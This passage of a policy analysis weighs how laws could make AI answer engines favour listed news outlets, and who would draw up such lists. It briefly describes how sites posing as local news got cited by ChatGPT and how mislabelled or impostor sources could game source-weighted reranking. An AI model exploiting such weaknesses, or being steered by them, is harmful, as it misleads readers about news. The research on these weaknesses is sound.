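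Websites that only pose as local papers could take a place reserved for local news. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, reported for the American broadcaster NPR that ChatGPT was citing such sites in answers about congressional races, while Google's products avoided promoting them. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) puts the count at 19 answers, about half of those NPR tested. One site, the *Kalamazoo Beacon*, had published 16 stories, all about the same candidate. NPR could not find out who was behind the sites. A quota would make such sites more valuable to their operators.

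Genuine local papers vary in quality too. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran 186,000 articles through the AI detector Pangram, whose maker employs some of the researchers. It flagged 9.3% of articles at papers with a circulation below 100,000 as wholly or partly AI-written, against 1.7% at larger papers. A quota based only on size or location would reward the flagged articles along with the others.

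The third option is a rule tied to the place in the question. When someone asks about Kelmouth, the engine would have to search for Kelmouth by name, look for independent reporting from there and consider it before writing. It would not have to cite a weak article. The rule would act on the search terms, where the location experiment found a clear effect. ChatGPT already does part of this. Koskie has suggested something similar for Australia, with incentives for AI companies to build geographical location into their systems.

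Such a rule should depend on the place the question is about, not where the user is. A woman in London whose father lives in Kelmouth needs the *Courier* as much as he does, but a rule based on her location would give her London papers. Under a rule based on the question, the engine also wouldn't have to track anyone. It would need a location only for questions such as "Why is the ferry not running?", and it could ask the user.

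The rule would need to mention journalism explicitly, or engines could comply by citing the council and police pages they already use. Somebody would also have to record which outlets cover which places, and exclude outlets like the *Beacon*. In some countries, favouring nearby sources would promote state-controlled media. Carragher reports that when people asked in a country's own language, AI systems cited state-controlled outlets 1.65 times as often as commercial ones with similar traffic, mainly because of Russia and China.

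For the ferry question, the rule about place is the best of the three. It gives the *Courier* a chance because the paper covers Kelmouth, and the broadcaster can still earn a citation with better reporting. The rule works less well in a national emergency, when a listed broadcaster may have the only confirmed account, so a country might reasonably use a national list for emergencies and the place rule the rest of the time. Neither rule would help the *Courier* if its paywall or crawler settings kept the engine out.

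## What a prominence rule would change inside an answer engine

A law requiring engines to give listed sources "appropriate" prominence would leave engineers to work out what to change. They have five main options, and each affects the answer differently.

| Way to comply | Effect on relevance | Outlets that lose a place |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict the source pool | The engine may have nothing relevant left to use | Every unlisted outlet, on every question |
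| Boost listed sources in reranking | Each swap costs less than the size of the boost | Unlisted outlets that only just made the cut |
| Reserve a citation slot | The cost could be large, but only in one place | The lowest-scoring unlisted outlet, unless the engine adds a place |
| Instruct the model | Hard to predict | Hard to predict |
| Show a separate panel | None within the answer | None within the answer, though the panel takes up screen space |

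### Restricting the source pool

The strictest option would let the engine search only the pages of listed sources. If the list contained only public broadcasters, the engine would have just a few sentences from which to explain the Kelmouth ferry, and no inspection report. If it contained every recognised news publisher, the engine would lose the forum thread and the ferry company's page but keep the *Courier*, and its answer might improve.

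Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, tested this design on a public website that answers Icelanders' questions about the European Union. Before Iceland's August 2026 referendum on reopening membership talks, they asked Google's Gemini models 287 questions twice. In one round the models could use only the website's archive of expert-written articles, and in the other they searched the open web. Five social science students with a background in European affairs reviewed 449 of the answers.

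The reviewers judged that the models answered the question in 91.5% of cases when using the open web and 48.5% when using the archive. When the archive had nothing suitable, the models usually reported this instead of guessing. When it did cover the question, the answers based on it were somewhat better. Reviewers would have published 87% of them with minor edits, compared with 72% of the web answers.

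The archive dated from 2011 to 2013, so this was a severe test. A list of working newsrooms would leave fewer gaps, but some would remain wherever the listed outlets do little reporting, as in Kelmouth.

In 35% of the answers drawn from the open web, a reviewer objected to at least one source, usually because they considered it untrustworthy. These answers were not significantly worse at addressing the question or avoiding invented facts, and their Icelandic read about as well. Readers would therefore have little sign in the text that a source was weak.

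A public body might reasonably prefer "I can't answer that" to an answer based on a partisan blog. But this design would be drastic for a general-purpose engine, and it goes much further than anything the EBU has requested.

### Boosting listed sources

A gentler method acts on reranking. Each listed source gets a fixed bonus, *b*:

new score = relevance + *b* for listed sources

new score = relevance for all other sources

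Suppose the engine has three citation slots and four candidate pages for the ferry question. The national broadcaster and a second public broadcaster are listed, and the news agency and the *Courier* are not. The scores are invented, and bold marks the three pages the engine cites.

| Source | Relevance | *b* = 0.05 | *b* = 0.11 | *b* = 0.11, *Courier* also listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News agency | **0.82** | **0.82** | **0.82** | **0.82** |
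| *Courier* | **0.80** | **0.80** | 0.80 | **0.91** |
| National broadcaster | **0.76** | **0.81** | **0.87** | **0.87** |
| Second public broadcaster | 0.70 | 0.75 | **0.81** | 0.81 |

A boost of 0.05 changes only the order: the national broadcaster moves up from third to second, and the *Courier* drops to third. With a boost of 0.11, the second broadcaster overtakes the *Courier* by 0.01 and takes the last slot, so the answer no longer mentions the corrosion. If the *Courier* is listed too, it comes first and the second broadcaster drops out.

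The company might not notice the harm at 0.11, because the average relevance of the three cited pages falls only from 0.79 to 0.76. The drop is small because the relevance score doesn't reflect that the *Courier* is the only source with the inspection report.

No single value of *b* is safe for every question. Here the *Courier* keeps its place under any boost below 0.10, the gap between it and the second broadcaster. If the gap were 0.02, a boost of 0.05 would remove the *Courier*.

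As a safeguard, the rule could boost only the highest-scoring listed page. With *b* at 0.11, the national broadcaster would then lead with 0.87, the second broadcaster would stay at 0.70, and the *Courier* would keep its place. The rule could move at most one listed source into the answer, and only if that source was nearly as relevant as the page it replaced.

Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built a small system that ranks health information partly by source. They multiplied each page's relevance by a weight for its type of source: 0.95 for peer-reviewed research, 0.90 for government, 0.75 for established news and 0.35 for unknown sources. The share of relevant documents in the top five rose from 48% to 72%. But the test used only 120 documents and ten queries, and the researchers chose the weights by hand.

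They also planted ten misleading documents. The documents' share of the top five fell only from 32% to 28%, and it rose for two of the ten queries. The researchers warn that someone could bypass the weights entirely by giving a misleading page a false source label.

Honest labelling mistakes would also affect the ranking. If the software filed the *Courier* under "unknown", the paper's score would fall from 0.80 to 0.28, and a ministry notice half as relevant would rank above it with 0.36.

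The law would also need to define the size of the preference. *Pareto Optimal Re-ranking with Semi-Automated Content Credibility Detection* (2026) describes experiments on social media feeds in which adjusting one setting produced everything from an unchanged feed to one sorted purely by credibility. A law that required "a boost" without specifying its size would permit either extreme.

### Reserving a citation slot

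A law could instead require every news answer to cite at least one listed source. This would change nothing for the ferry question, because the national broadcaster already has the third slot. Reserving two slots would remove the *Courier*, as the larger boost did.

The risk is greater when the listed sources have little relevant material. Suppose a resident asks about a planning dispute, the best listed page has a relevance of 0.30, and the third-placed unlisted page has 0.75. A boost of 0.11 would leave the listed page out, while a reserved slot would put it in place of the unlisted page, lowering the relevance of that slot by 0.45. A minimum relevance score would prevent this, but the company would decide how to calculate relevance.

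A reserved slot also wouldn't stop an engine from misreporting the source it cites, as some did in the EBU's study. Fast Company Middle East's *Publishers can't control AI answers. They can't ignore them either* describes several chatbots that confirmed a false story about an Iranian attack on an oil tanker and cited Snopes, a fact-checking site that had debunked it. In the February tests by Suzgun and colleagues, chatbots that cited sources more often were not reliably more accurate (rank correlation 0.31, p = 0.54), though six chatbots are too few to rule out a link.

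Even if the model reads the listed page, its answer may follow other pages instead. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 openly available models conflicting facts about invented people and places, attributed to invented sources. The models generally preferred facts from government agencies and newspapers to those from individuals and social media users. They also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation, and most slightly favoured a newspaper from the same place as the subject.

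Models could reverse these preferences when a less trusted source's claim appeared more than once. Retraining reduced this effect by up to 79%, but an engine's developer would have to choose to do it.

In Kelmouth, a dozen national papers carry the agency's report. If the engine passed several copies to the model alongside one page from a listed source, the model might follow the agency's version because it appears more often. Removing duplicates before they reach the model could therefore improve accuracy as much as reserving a slot for a listed source.

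### Instructing the model

The easiest way to comply is to add a sentence to the instructions the model receives with every question, such as "Prefer public service broadcasters when answering questions about the news". But models already favor some news outlets over others, and instructions don't reliably change which ones.

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed experiments on news, which tested twelve models from OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek. In one test, the researchers wrote pairs of stories with the same content in different words, attached the names of two outlets, and asked the model which story met higher journalistic standards. They varied the order of the stories and repeated the test with many outlets, so a model that judged only the text should have chosen each outlet about half the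 time.

Most of the larger models clearly favoured certain outlets, and models with strong preferences largely agreed on which ones. The smaller models usually had weaker preferences. When the researchers asked the models directly to rank outlets, the rankings didn't always match the models' choices between stories. A company therefore can't rely on asking its engine how it treats the *Courier*.

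The form of a source's name also mattered. GPT-4.1 Nano chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time when given the service's full name, but only 53% of the time when given its X handle. The researchers warn that impostors could exploit such weaknesses by imitating a trusted name.

The researchers then tested models on real journalism, using 3,855 news events from AllSides, a website that groups left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage of the same story. For each event, a model had to choose the best of three articles. The researchers sometimes showed the outlets' names, sometimes hid them, and sometimes swapped them, so that an article from a right-leaning outlet appeared under a left-leaning outlet's name.

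Showing models the outlets' names substantially changed which articles they chose, and swapping the names shifted the balance again. Most models preferred left-leaning and centrist outlets, but right-leaning articles did better under those outlets' names, so some of the apparent preference for the outlets' journalism was a preference for their names.

In another version, the researchers told the models not to be "swayed by your preconceived notions about certain news sources" and to focus on the article's quality. This barely reduced the bias and sometimes increased it.

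The twelve models were small or are now old. Two were the lighter versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and the other ten had between about 1 and 15 billion parameters, the values a model learns in training. Current answer engines run on much stronger models, which may follow such an instruction better. The experiment also asked models to pick an article, whereas an answer engine writes an answer from several articles.

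*Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, but on shopping, hotels and academic papers, and found that the preferences persisted. When a favoured shop's name replaced an unfavoured one on the same product, GPT-5.6 Luna chose that product 27 percentage points more often, and Gemini 3.7 Flash 38.5 points. Within the Qwen and Llama families, newer models had stronger preferences than older ones.

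The preference could also outweigh quality. Song and colleagues looked at pairs in which one item met one fewer of the user's requirements and the model chose only one of the two. In the typical case, models chose the worse item 68% of the time when it came from a favoured source and the better one came from an unfavoured source, but only 2% of the time when the sources were swapped.

Whether an instruction works seems to depend on what it asks for. Song and colleagues told five models that a shop's web address had no relation to its prices, and the models' choices hardly changed. When they told the models that the unfavoured shop was usually cheap, the favoured shop's share of choices fell by between 7 and 23 percentage points. Khan and colleagues got a similar result with Amazon sellers. GPT-4.1 Nano chose the cheapest seller 70% of the time when asked to put price first, up from 48%.

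An instruction to prefer broadcasters might therefore work better than one to treat all outlets alike. A company can't make its model even-handed simply by telling it to be, which is a problem for search neutrality. Instructions to favor particular sources seem to help, but only modestly. In Iceland, Einarsson and colleagues gave Gemini a list of trusted websites and told it to prefer them. Those websites received 21% of citations with the list and 12% without it, so even with the list about four in five citations went elsewhere.

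The same study found that the service cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source, in none of its 287 web answers. In a separate run a few days apart, the researchers put the same questions to the same model but made it return its citations as a structured list. RÚV received 50 citations with the trusted list in the instructions and 50 without it. Timing or output format seems to have mattered far more than the instruction.

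A company could add a sentence to its engine's instructions in good faith, and the engine might still cite listed sources no more than before. The company also couldn't precisely adjust the result, because a sentence has no equivalent of *b*. A rule that accepted an instruction as compliance would therefore guarantee very little, and the company would need to measure what its engine cites.

Retraining is more powerful. Song and colleagues trained three small models on pairs of products in which the better product carried Amazon's name 80% of the time. The models then chose Amazon about 80% of the time even when both products were equally good, up from between 54% and 63% before the training. Balanced training brought the figure close to 50%. A developer could presumably teach a model to favour listed broadcasters in the same way, but the preference would be hard to switch off after an emergency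 and might spread to questions unrelated to news.

### Showing a separate panel

The last option leaves the answer alone and places a labelled panel of listed sources beside it, so no outlet loses a citation.

A panel can also show that an account is disputed. If the *Courier* is listed, a resident might read an answer about spare parts and see the headline "Inspectors found corrosion in ferry hull" beside it, without clicking. This would restore part of what the page of ten links offered. If only broadcasters are listed, the panel might show no more than "Kelmouth ferry service suspended".

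The panel's weakness is that people can ignore it. It would also push ordinary links further down a phone screen, and a voice assistant would have to read the headlines aloud. Still, it is the only one of the five designs that can't make the answer itself worse, so it would be a sensible place for a regulator to start.

### Sources that block AI crawlers

All five designs assume that the engine can read the listed source. If an outlet blocks the company's crawler and the company respects the block, the engine can't cite the outlet's own pages.

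Reputable news sites are more likely than misinformation sites to block AI crawlers. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) examined the robots.txt files of about 3,200 reputable news sites and 500 misinformation sites, classified using Media Bias/Fact Check ratings. It found that 60% of the reputable sites disallowed at least one AI crawler entirely, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The reputable share had risen from 23% in September 2023 to nearly 60% in May 2025. Isis Blachez, who leads NewsGuard's work on AI, described the same pattern to Fast Company Middle East.

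The 60% figure overstates the problem for answer engines, because companies use different crawlers for different jobs. A publisher may block GPTBot, which collects training material for OpenAI's models, but allow ChatGPT-User, which fetches a page when somebody asks a question. Between 40% and 50% of the reputable sites blocked ChatGPT-User. Blocking on that scale is largely limited to news publishers. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) puts the share of sites that block at 6.5% in a broader sample.

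According to *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025), Google gives publishers one setting, Google-Extended, that controls whether it may use a site's content both to train its Gemini models and to ground the models' answers. A publisher that opts out of training therefore also reduces its chances of appearing in Gemini's answers.

Outlets that block crawlers can change a rule's effect in unexpected ways. If the national broadcaster in Kelmouth blocked the engine and the boost was 0.11, the *Courier* would take the free slot with a score of 0.80. The resident would learn about the corrosion only because the broadcaster had refused access. A source pool restricted to reputable outlets would shrink most, because so many of those outlets block crawlers.

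A duty on answer engines to cite certain outlets therefore needs a matching duty or deal for those outlets to supply their content, like the must-offer rules for television apps. The simplest rule would suspend the engine's duty towards any outlet that blocks it, but then a broadcaster that wanted prominence would have to open its pages to the engine even if it disliked the terms.

Licences could replace a supply duty, but some would favour one engine over its rivals. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* describes news outlets that block every major AI crawler except one, because they have a licensing agreement with the company that runs it. If such an outlet were listed, that company could comply at once, while its rivals would have to buy a licence or break the law. A fair rule would require listed outlets to offer every regulated engine access on similar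 terms.

Access to a page also seems to affect whether an engine names its owner. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (Tannenbaum, 2026), which uses data on commercial brands from the marketing firm Aiso, reports that GPT models named a brand in 2.8% of answers when neither the brand nor its website appeared in the search, and in 49% when they cited its website. The pattern may differ for news outlets, since other publications often credit them.

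### What readers would gain

The most direct evidence about readers comes from an Ipsos survey of 1,000 people in the UK, conducted for the Association of Online Publishers, a British trade body whose members would gain from more citations and better payment. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026) reports that trust in an AI answer was above 90% when people completely trusted the source it cited, about 25% when they neither trusted nor distrusted the source, and about 10% when they completely distrusted it.

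This suggests that familiar names influence readers, which is what broadcasters hope for. But more trust helps readers only if the answer deserves it. If an engine cites the BBC for something the BBC never reported, the name makes the mistake more convincing. The tanker story could have misled anyone who trusted Snopes and didn't open the link. A prominence rule would put trusted names on more answers, including wrong ones, so it could leave some readers worse off unless engines also reported those sources accurately.

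The survey also implies that citing a listed source could lower some readers' trust in an answer. A reader who completely distrusts the national broadcaster might dismiss a correct report about the ferry because the broadcaster's name is on it. A rule that required one source would have this effect on that source's strongest critics, while a longer list might let the engine cite an outlet they accept.

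Readers could check the answer by opening the source, but only a minority say they would. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) also describes the same study, in which 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click on at least one media link in an answer, compared with 34% for a Google search with an AI Overview and 37% for AI Mode. An AI Overview made people 18% less likely to click through.

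These are statements of intention, and Pew's tracking data on AI Overviews suggest that people click far less often than they say. So a panel or a reserved citation would bring broadcasters few visitors, and any benefit to most readers would come from the text of the answer and the sources it names.

The public case for a prominence rule depends most on whether people learn more, which is also where there is the least evidence. Kerche and colleagues cite earlier research in which readers understood material better when an AI system's text moved further from the wording of its sources, but found it harder to see where the information came from. That is a reason to let engines summarise, but it doesn't show whether readers learn more from summaries of listed sources than from summaries of sources the engine would have chosen itself.

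No published experiment appears to have tested whether a prominence rule changes what people learn or believe, though one would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could randomly assign people to an ordinary engine or one with a prominence rule, let them ask about the week's news, and then give both groups the same quiz. Some answers should contain deliberate errors attributed to trusted news sources, to test whether the rule makes people more likely to believe those errors.

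The test would need about 1,200 people in each group to reliably detect a difference as large as Ofcom's five-point gap in news knowledge. Changing one citation in an answer probably has a smaller effect, and detecting an effect half as large would take roughly four times as many people. The quiz should also cover local stories like the Kelmouth ferry, because a rule that raised scores on national news could lower scores on local news.

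## Who would decide which sources qualify?

Every way of complying with a prominence rule starts from a list of outlets that somebody has to write. In a September 2026 summary of the British plan, Enders Analysis says that quality news is extremely difficult to define, that designating providers is almost as tricky, and that somebody has to settle who makes these decisions. It describes the plan as a collision between parts of the media that are regulated completely differently. Ofcom can fine a broadcaster for a slanted bulletin, but newspapers are free to be partisan. A definition based on broadcasting standards would exclude almost every newspaper, and one based on what newspapers and broadcasters have in common would be too loose to guarantee much.

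### Four tests for a listed source

| Test | What it examines | Who decides | An outlet it could get wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Whether the law makes the outlet a public service broadcaster | Parliament | Lets in Hungary's M1 under Viktor Orbán |
| Organisation | Whether the outlet has editors, a code and a complaints procedure | Whoever applies the statute | Would have let in RT while it had a British licence |
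| Certified process | How the newsroom works | A private auditor | Could keep out the *Courier* |
| Rated output | How reliable the outlet's journalism is | A ratings company | Keeps out Newsmax, wrongly in Newsmax's view |

Legal status is the easiest test to apply because nobody has to assess the journalism. It fails when an outlet keeps its status after its journalism gets worse. M1, the news channel of Hungary's public broadcaster, had a legal duty of balance throughout Orbán's sixteen years as prime minister. But according to DW's *Hungary public media reform begins with black screen apology* (2026), it railed against the EU and independent journalists, gave opposition politicians almost no airtime, and at times repeated Russian propaganda about Ukraine unfiltered. A rule that favoured public broadcasters by status would have given M1 prominence in AI answers to Hungarians' questions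 about the war.

For the organisational test, British ministers suggested starting with the Online Safety Act's definition of a "recognised news publisher". Parliament wrote that definition to protect news publishers' posts from hasty removal by large platforms. A generous definition does little harm there, because protecting one publisher's posts does not disadvantage others. When publishers are given prominence, however, every additional one competes for the same few places. Gemma Erskine, a lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *UK looks to reshape public service media*, says the definition may not be fit for this purpose and warns of a fine line between prioritising reliable news and accidental censorship.

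The definition includes licensed broadcasters. RT, the Russian state's international channel, held a British licence until Ofcom revoked it in March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine. If the definition had existed before then, RT would have met it.

Publishers can also meet the complaints condition with a procedure they run themselves. In Kelmouth, the ferry company's *Gazette* could hire two writers, adopt a code and open a complaints inbox. The Press Recognition Panel objects to this loophole in *PRP publishes response to the Government’s media Green Paper consultation* (2026) and asks for independently verified criteria.

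The Press Recognition Panel mainly criticises IPSO, the complaints body to which most large newspapers belong. Its *PRP statement on the Government's Media Green Paper* (2026) reports that in each year from 2023 to 2025, fewer than 1% of the complaints IPSO recorded led to an upheld decision at a hearing. That percentage is hard to interpret, because many complaints to any press body concern matters outside its code or end in a settlement. The panel's other finding, that IPSO has never fined a publisher, is stronger evidence of weak enforcement.

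The panel would list only publishers that join a regulator it has approved, and Impress is currently the only one. This would exclude the *Guardian*, the paper ChatGPT cited most in IPPR's test, because it belongs to neither Impress nor IPSO and handles complaints itself. The panel also has an interest in the result, since its own recognition system would become the way onto the list.

Any newsroom can apply for a certificate. The best-known scheme, the Journalism Trust Initiative, was started by the campaign group Reporters Without Borders. Newsrooms disclose details such as who owns them and how they correct mistakes, and an outside auditor checks what they disclose. EBRA, a French group of regional newspapers, holds the certificate, according to Peyrègne's *A Framework for Labelling and Identifying News Sources*. A weekly paper with three reporters may not have the money or time for an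 audit, so this test could exclude the only outlet with the inspection report on the ferry. It could also admit a well-run newsroom that got the ferry story wrong, because the auditor examines procedures, not each article.

Ratings come closest to judging the journalism itself. NewsGuard rates more than 35,000 publishers, but a small weekly could still be missing, and an engine would have to decide whether to treat unrated outlets as unreliable. Rated outlets also dispute their scores. Techdirt's *Newsmax Didn’t Like Its NewsGuard Rating, So The FTC Attacked NewsGuard* (2026) gives a hostile account of one dispute, involving the conservative American broadcaster Newsmax. A law that adopted NewsGuard's ratings would keep Newsmax off the list without anyone having settled whether its complaint is justified.

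### How governments capture lists

Media capture is slower than censorship and usually legal in form. The Council of Europe committee report by Grippo describes four methods. Governments turn public broadcasters into mouthpieces, fill media regulators with political appointees, steer state money such as advertising to friendly outlets, and use state banks to help loyal businesspeople buy private media. A prominence rule would make the first two methods more useful to governments, because controlling the broadcaster or the regulator would also let them influence what AI engines cite.

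Hungary's government used all four. After winning the 2010 election, it rewrote the media laws, created a new regulator and staffed the key bodies with supporters. In 2011 most independent journalists left the public broadcaster or lost their jobs there. In November 2018, businesspeople close to Orbán donated more than 476 broadcast, print and online outlets to a single foundation. Many of these outlets would probably have met a definition like Britain's, since a captured newspaper still has editors, several writers and a code. A longer list therefore gives no protection if one political group can acquire most of the outlets on it.

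Péter Magyar's government, which took office in May 2026, has begun to reverse this. On 7 July, M1 replaced its news with a black screen and an apology for years of lying. It aired its next bulletin on 20 August, according to CEETV's *Hungarian public news back on air after media reforms* (2026). In the six weeks between, an engine legally required to cite M1 would have had only old bulletins to use, if any.

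The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ), a press freedom group, warns in *Hungary’s initial media reforms are promising but lasting safeguards still needed* (2026) that the reforms could replace one party's control with another's. It welcomes the changes but points out that parliament passed the June media law without meaningful consultation. A list that relied on M1's legal status would not reflect a change in which party controlled the channel.

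Hungary is the extreme case but not the only one. Grippo cites a 2025 study of seven EU countries that found public broadcasters vulnerable to political influence. In Slovakia, the government changed the broadcaster's legal status and could then replace the managers with its own appointees. Yet the paragraph in which Grippo's committee calls for public service media to have prominence does not require them to be independent. The committee adopted the text on 22 June 2026, fifteen days before M1 apologised. Other paragraphs ask governments to protect broadcasters' independence, but a country could adopt the prominence rule and ignore those paragraphs.

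Russia gained control over a news service's sources without ordering it to promote any outlet. A 2016 law, in force from January 2017, made aggregators with more than a million daily users responsible for the accuracy of the news they showed, except for stories copied word for word from media registered with the state. Yandex.News, then Russia's leading aggregator, limited its headlines to registered outlets. Its ranking software could remain automatic because it chose only from those outlets. In March 2022 Lev Gershenzon, a former head of the service, accused Yandex of hiding the war in Ukraine from its users. Later that year Yandex sold the service to VK, a company with close links to the state.

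A democratic country could produce a milder version of this by accident. Suppose a law made AI companies liable for false answers about the news unless the answers relied on a listed source. If the *Courier* were unlisted, a cautious company would drop it, even though the law didn't require it to.

China's system is more direct. Online news services may republish reports only from sources on an approved list published by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The October 2021 edition had 1,358 entries, roughly four times as many as the 2016 edition, but it dropped Caixin, a business news group known for its investigations. A regulator could present the longer list as more diverse, although aggregator readers had lost one of the country's most independent newsrooms. The list works like a restricted source pool, the strictest of the engine designs.

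These cases matter to companies that operate worldwide, because "public broadcaster" means different things in different countries. In 2021 the media researchers Marius Dragomir and Astrid Söderström classified 546 state-run outlets in 151 countries and found that about 80% lacked editorial independence. Many of those outlets would never qualify under a law like Britain's. But if an AI company adopted a simple worldwide rule of favouring each country's public broadcaster, it would be promoting government messages in much of the world.

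A company could try to exclude captured outlets with a flag like the one *NewsBench* uses for state-controlled media. Wilde and colleagues give Al Jazeera, RT and China's CGTN and Xinhua as examples, and they exempt the BBC, DW and the American public broadcasters NPR and PBS.

Experts found the flag harder to apply than these examples suggest. Their agreement was 0.93 out of 1 on the sources used to develop the guidelines, but 0.69 on a new set judged by experts who had not helped write the guidelines. Both sets were small, so the true gap is uncertain. An AI judge then reproduced the experts' final decisions almost perfectly, which shows that software can apply such a flag consistently, but not that Al Jazeera belongs in the same category as RT. Al Jazeera's defenders would point to its reporting from places where few other broadcasters work, and its critics to Qatar's funding and foreign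 policy, but the flag has only two values, so whoever sets it must choose between these views.

### Pressure on the people who judge

Having private raters judge the sources keeps ministers from drawing up the list, but governments can put pressure on raters too. In May 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, demanded extensive records from NewsGuard, including its methods, ratings and customers' names. U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings* reports that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had earlier accused the company of leading advertising boycotts to censor conservative media.

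NewsGuard sued in February 2026, and its complaint quoted the Supreme Court's statement in the NetChoice case that the government may not decide "what counts as the right balance of private expression" (NewsGuard, 2026). That argument would also count against an American prominence rule.

The FTC presents the matter as an ordinary competition case. Ferguson, in *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*, wrote that the agency was investigating whether advertisers and agencies had illegally agreed to withhold advertising by using shared lists of unsuitable publishers. Seventeen civil investigative demands were outstanding, many to organisations that don't rate news. He also found no sign that NewsGuard had changed what it published. These are fair points about the FTC's motive, but the demand was costly regardless. NewsGuard handed over 41,183 pages and said its legal costs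 had exceeded 28% of its revenue from the advertising services under investigation.

The FTC then restricted the market for the ratings. In April 2026, it announced action with several states against the largest advertising agencies (FTC, 2026). Under the settlement, three agency groups may not steer clients' money according to views on a news outlet's accuracy or journalistic standards unless the client explicitly asks. An earlier merger order had put similar limits on a fourth, Omnicom. The FTC dropped its demand for records the day after announcing the action, and a judge refused NewsGuard an injunction because it had not shown irreparable harm.

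NewsGuard appealed, and its lawyer argued on 6 October that the First Amendment restrains governments and protects private bodies, MediaPost's *NewsGuard Presses To Block FTC Omnicom-IPG Merger Condition* (2026) reports. The judges pressed him on what harm the FTC had caused, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*.

A government has investigated NewsGuard and issued orders restricting its customers. The orders concern advertising and don't cover AI answers, but they give AI companies a reason to avoid using NewsGuard's scores in reranking. NewsGuard says that no government should decide what news people consume. A law that used its scores to determine which sources qualify would fit poorly with that principle, and would give every later government a stronger motive to influence NewsGuard.

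Governments can also complain directly about the mix of outlets. In February 2026 Ferguson, the FTC chief, wrote to Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, accusing Apple of suppressing conservative outlets in its Apple News app. Fortune's *Trump’s FTC chief says he’s not the ‘speech police’* (2026) reports that Ferguson denied being the "speech police" and relied on the FTC's power to protect consumers from misleading claims. *FTC Warns Apple That Liberal Bias in Apple News*, a note by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, explains that the First Amendment prevents the FTC from dictating Apple's selection, so the letter treats an undisclosed political slant as a possible deception of users.

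The evidence in the letter came from a *New York Post* article and the Media Research Center, a conservative watchdog. A letter from Senator Blackburn's office cites the watchdog's count that 440 of 620 featured articles, or 71%, came from left-of-centre outlets. That percentage depends on who decides where the centre is, as did the results of Yang's analysis of AI citations. The same legal theory would apply fairly easily to an answer engine. An official writing a similar letter to OpenAI could already quote Yang's finding that AI engines seldom cite right-leaning outlets.

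France's dispute involved no official action. In late November 2025 President Emmanuel Macron said he favoured a professional label to distinguish news outlets, and pointed to the Journalism Trust Initiative. The *Journal du Dimanche*, a right-wing Sunday paper, warned of a "ministry of truth", and Bruno Retailleau, leader of the conservative Republicans, launched a petition. *Macron's campaign to fight fake news meets resistance from right-wing media* (The Star, 2025) reports that far-right leader Marine Le Pen said Macron's goal was to control information. Within days Macron told his cabinet that nobody had ever planned a state label.

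The certificate launched by Reporters Without Borders doesn't depend on any public authority, as La Croix (2025) pointed out. But opponents had another reason to be suspicious, because Reporters Without Borders had won a case in 2024 that made France's broadcasting regulator reconsider how it policed CNews, a conservative news channel. It would be hard to persuade CNews that the certificate was neutral, however careful the auditors were. A president's endorsement was enough to turn a voluntary standard into a party dispute, and opponents would have a stronger argument if a law gave certified outlets places in AI answers.

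### Which safeguards would have helped

| Safeguard | Hungary's M1 | Russia's aggregator law | China's source list | US action against NewsGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent body | Only if the government couldn't fill it | No | No | No, NewsGuard was already independent |
| Published criteria | Only if they tested the programmes | No, the exemption was public | No | No |
| Appeal to a court | Unlikely | No | No | Partly |
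| Review date | Only with an outside reviewer | No | No | Not relevant |
| Cap on the boost | Would have limited the harm | Yes, while it lasted | Yes, while it lasted | Would have lowered the stakes |

None of these safeguards would have lasted long in Russia or China, because a government that controls parliament and the courts can remove any of them. They matter more in a country like Hungary in 2010 or Britain now, where elections and courts work and a government has to capture institutions one at a time.

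The usual answer is an independent body, but its independence depends on how its members are appointed. The study Grippo cites recommends spreading nominations among several institutions, staggering members' terms and requiring a supermajority of, say, 60% for any parliamentary vote on members. Hungary set a higher threshold, two-thirds of parliament, for appointing members of its Media Council, but Orbán's party held more than two-thirds of the seats after the 2010 election. Labour won 63% of the seats in the House of Commons in 2024, so it could have met a 60% threshold without any opposition votes.

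Reserved places are a better protection. Hungary now plans a supervisory board for public media with three members each from the government side, the opposition and independent journalists' associations, so the government would need votes from one of the other groups. Long fixed terms would protect a fair regulator from a hostile new government, but they would protect a partisan one just as well. Magyar's government removed the head of the media regulator, András Koltay, on 1 July after accusing him of sustaining Orbán's propaganda system. CPJ calls the removal significant but says the new appointment process will be the real test.

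Britain's press recognition system puts two bodies between ministers and a newspaper: a panel that assesses regulators, and a regulator that deals with the papers. It is probably the best-insulated arrangement described here, but most large newspapers still refuse to join it, and it can't work if the outlets it is meant to protect don't trust it.

*Published criteria* help only if they measure the right thing. M1 would have passed a test of whether the law required balance, but failed one based on how much airtime opposition politicians received. Counting airtime is also easier to defend in court than a judgement about trustworthiness, though it suits broadcasters with a duty of impartiality and would be unfair to openly partisan newspapers. Each extra condition, such as the media literacy work that British ministers are considering, would give somebody another ground for removing an outlet.

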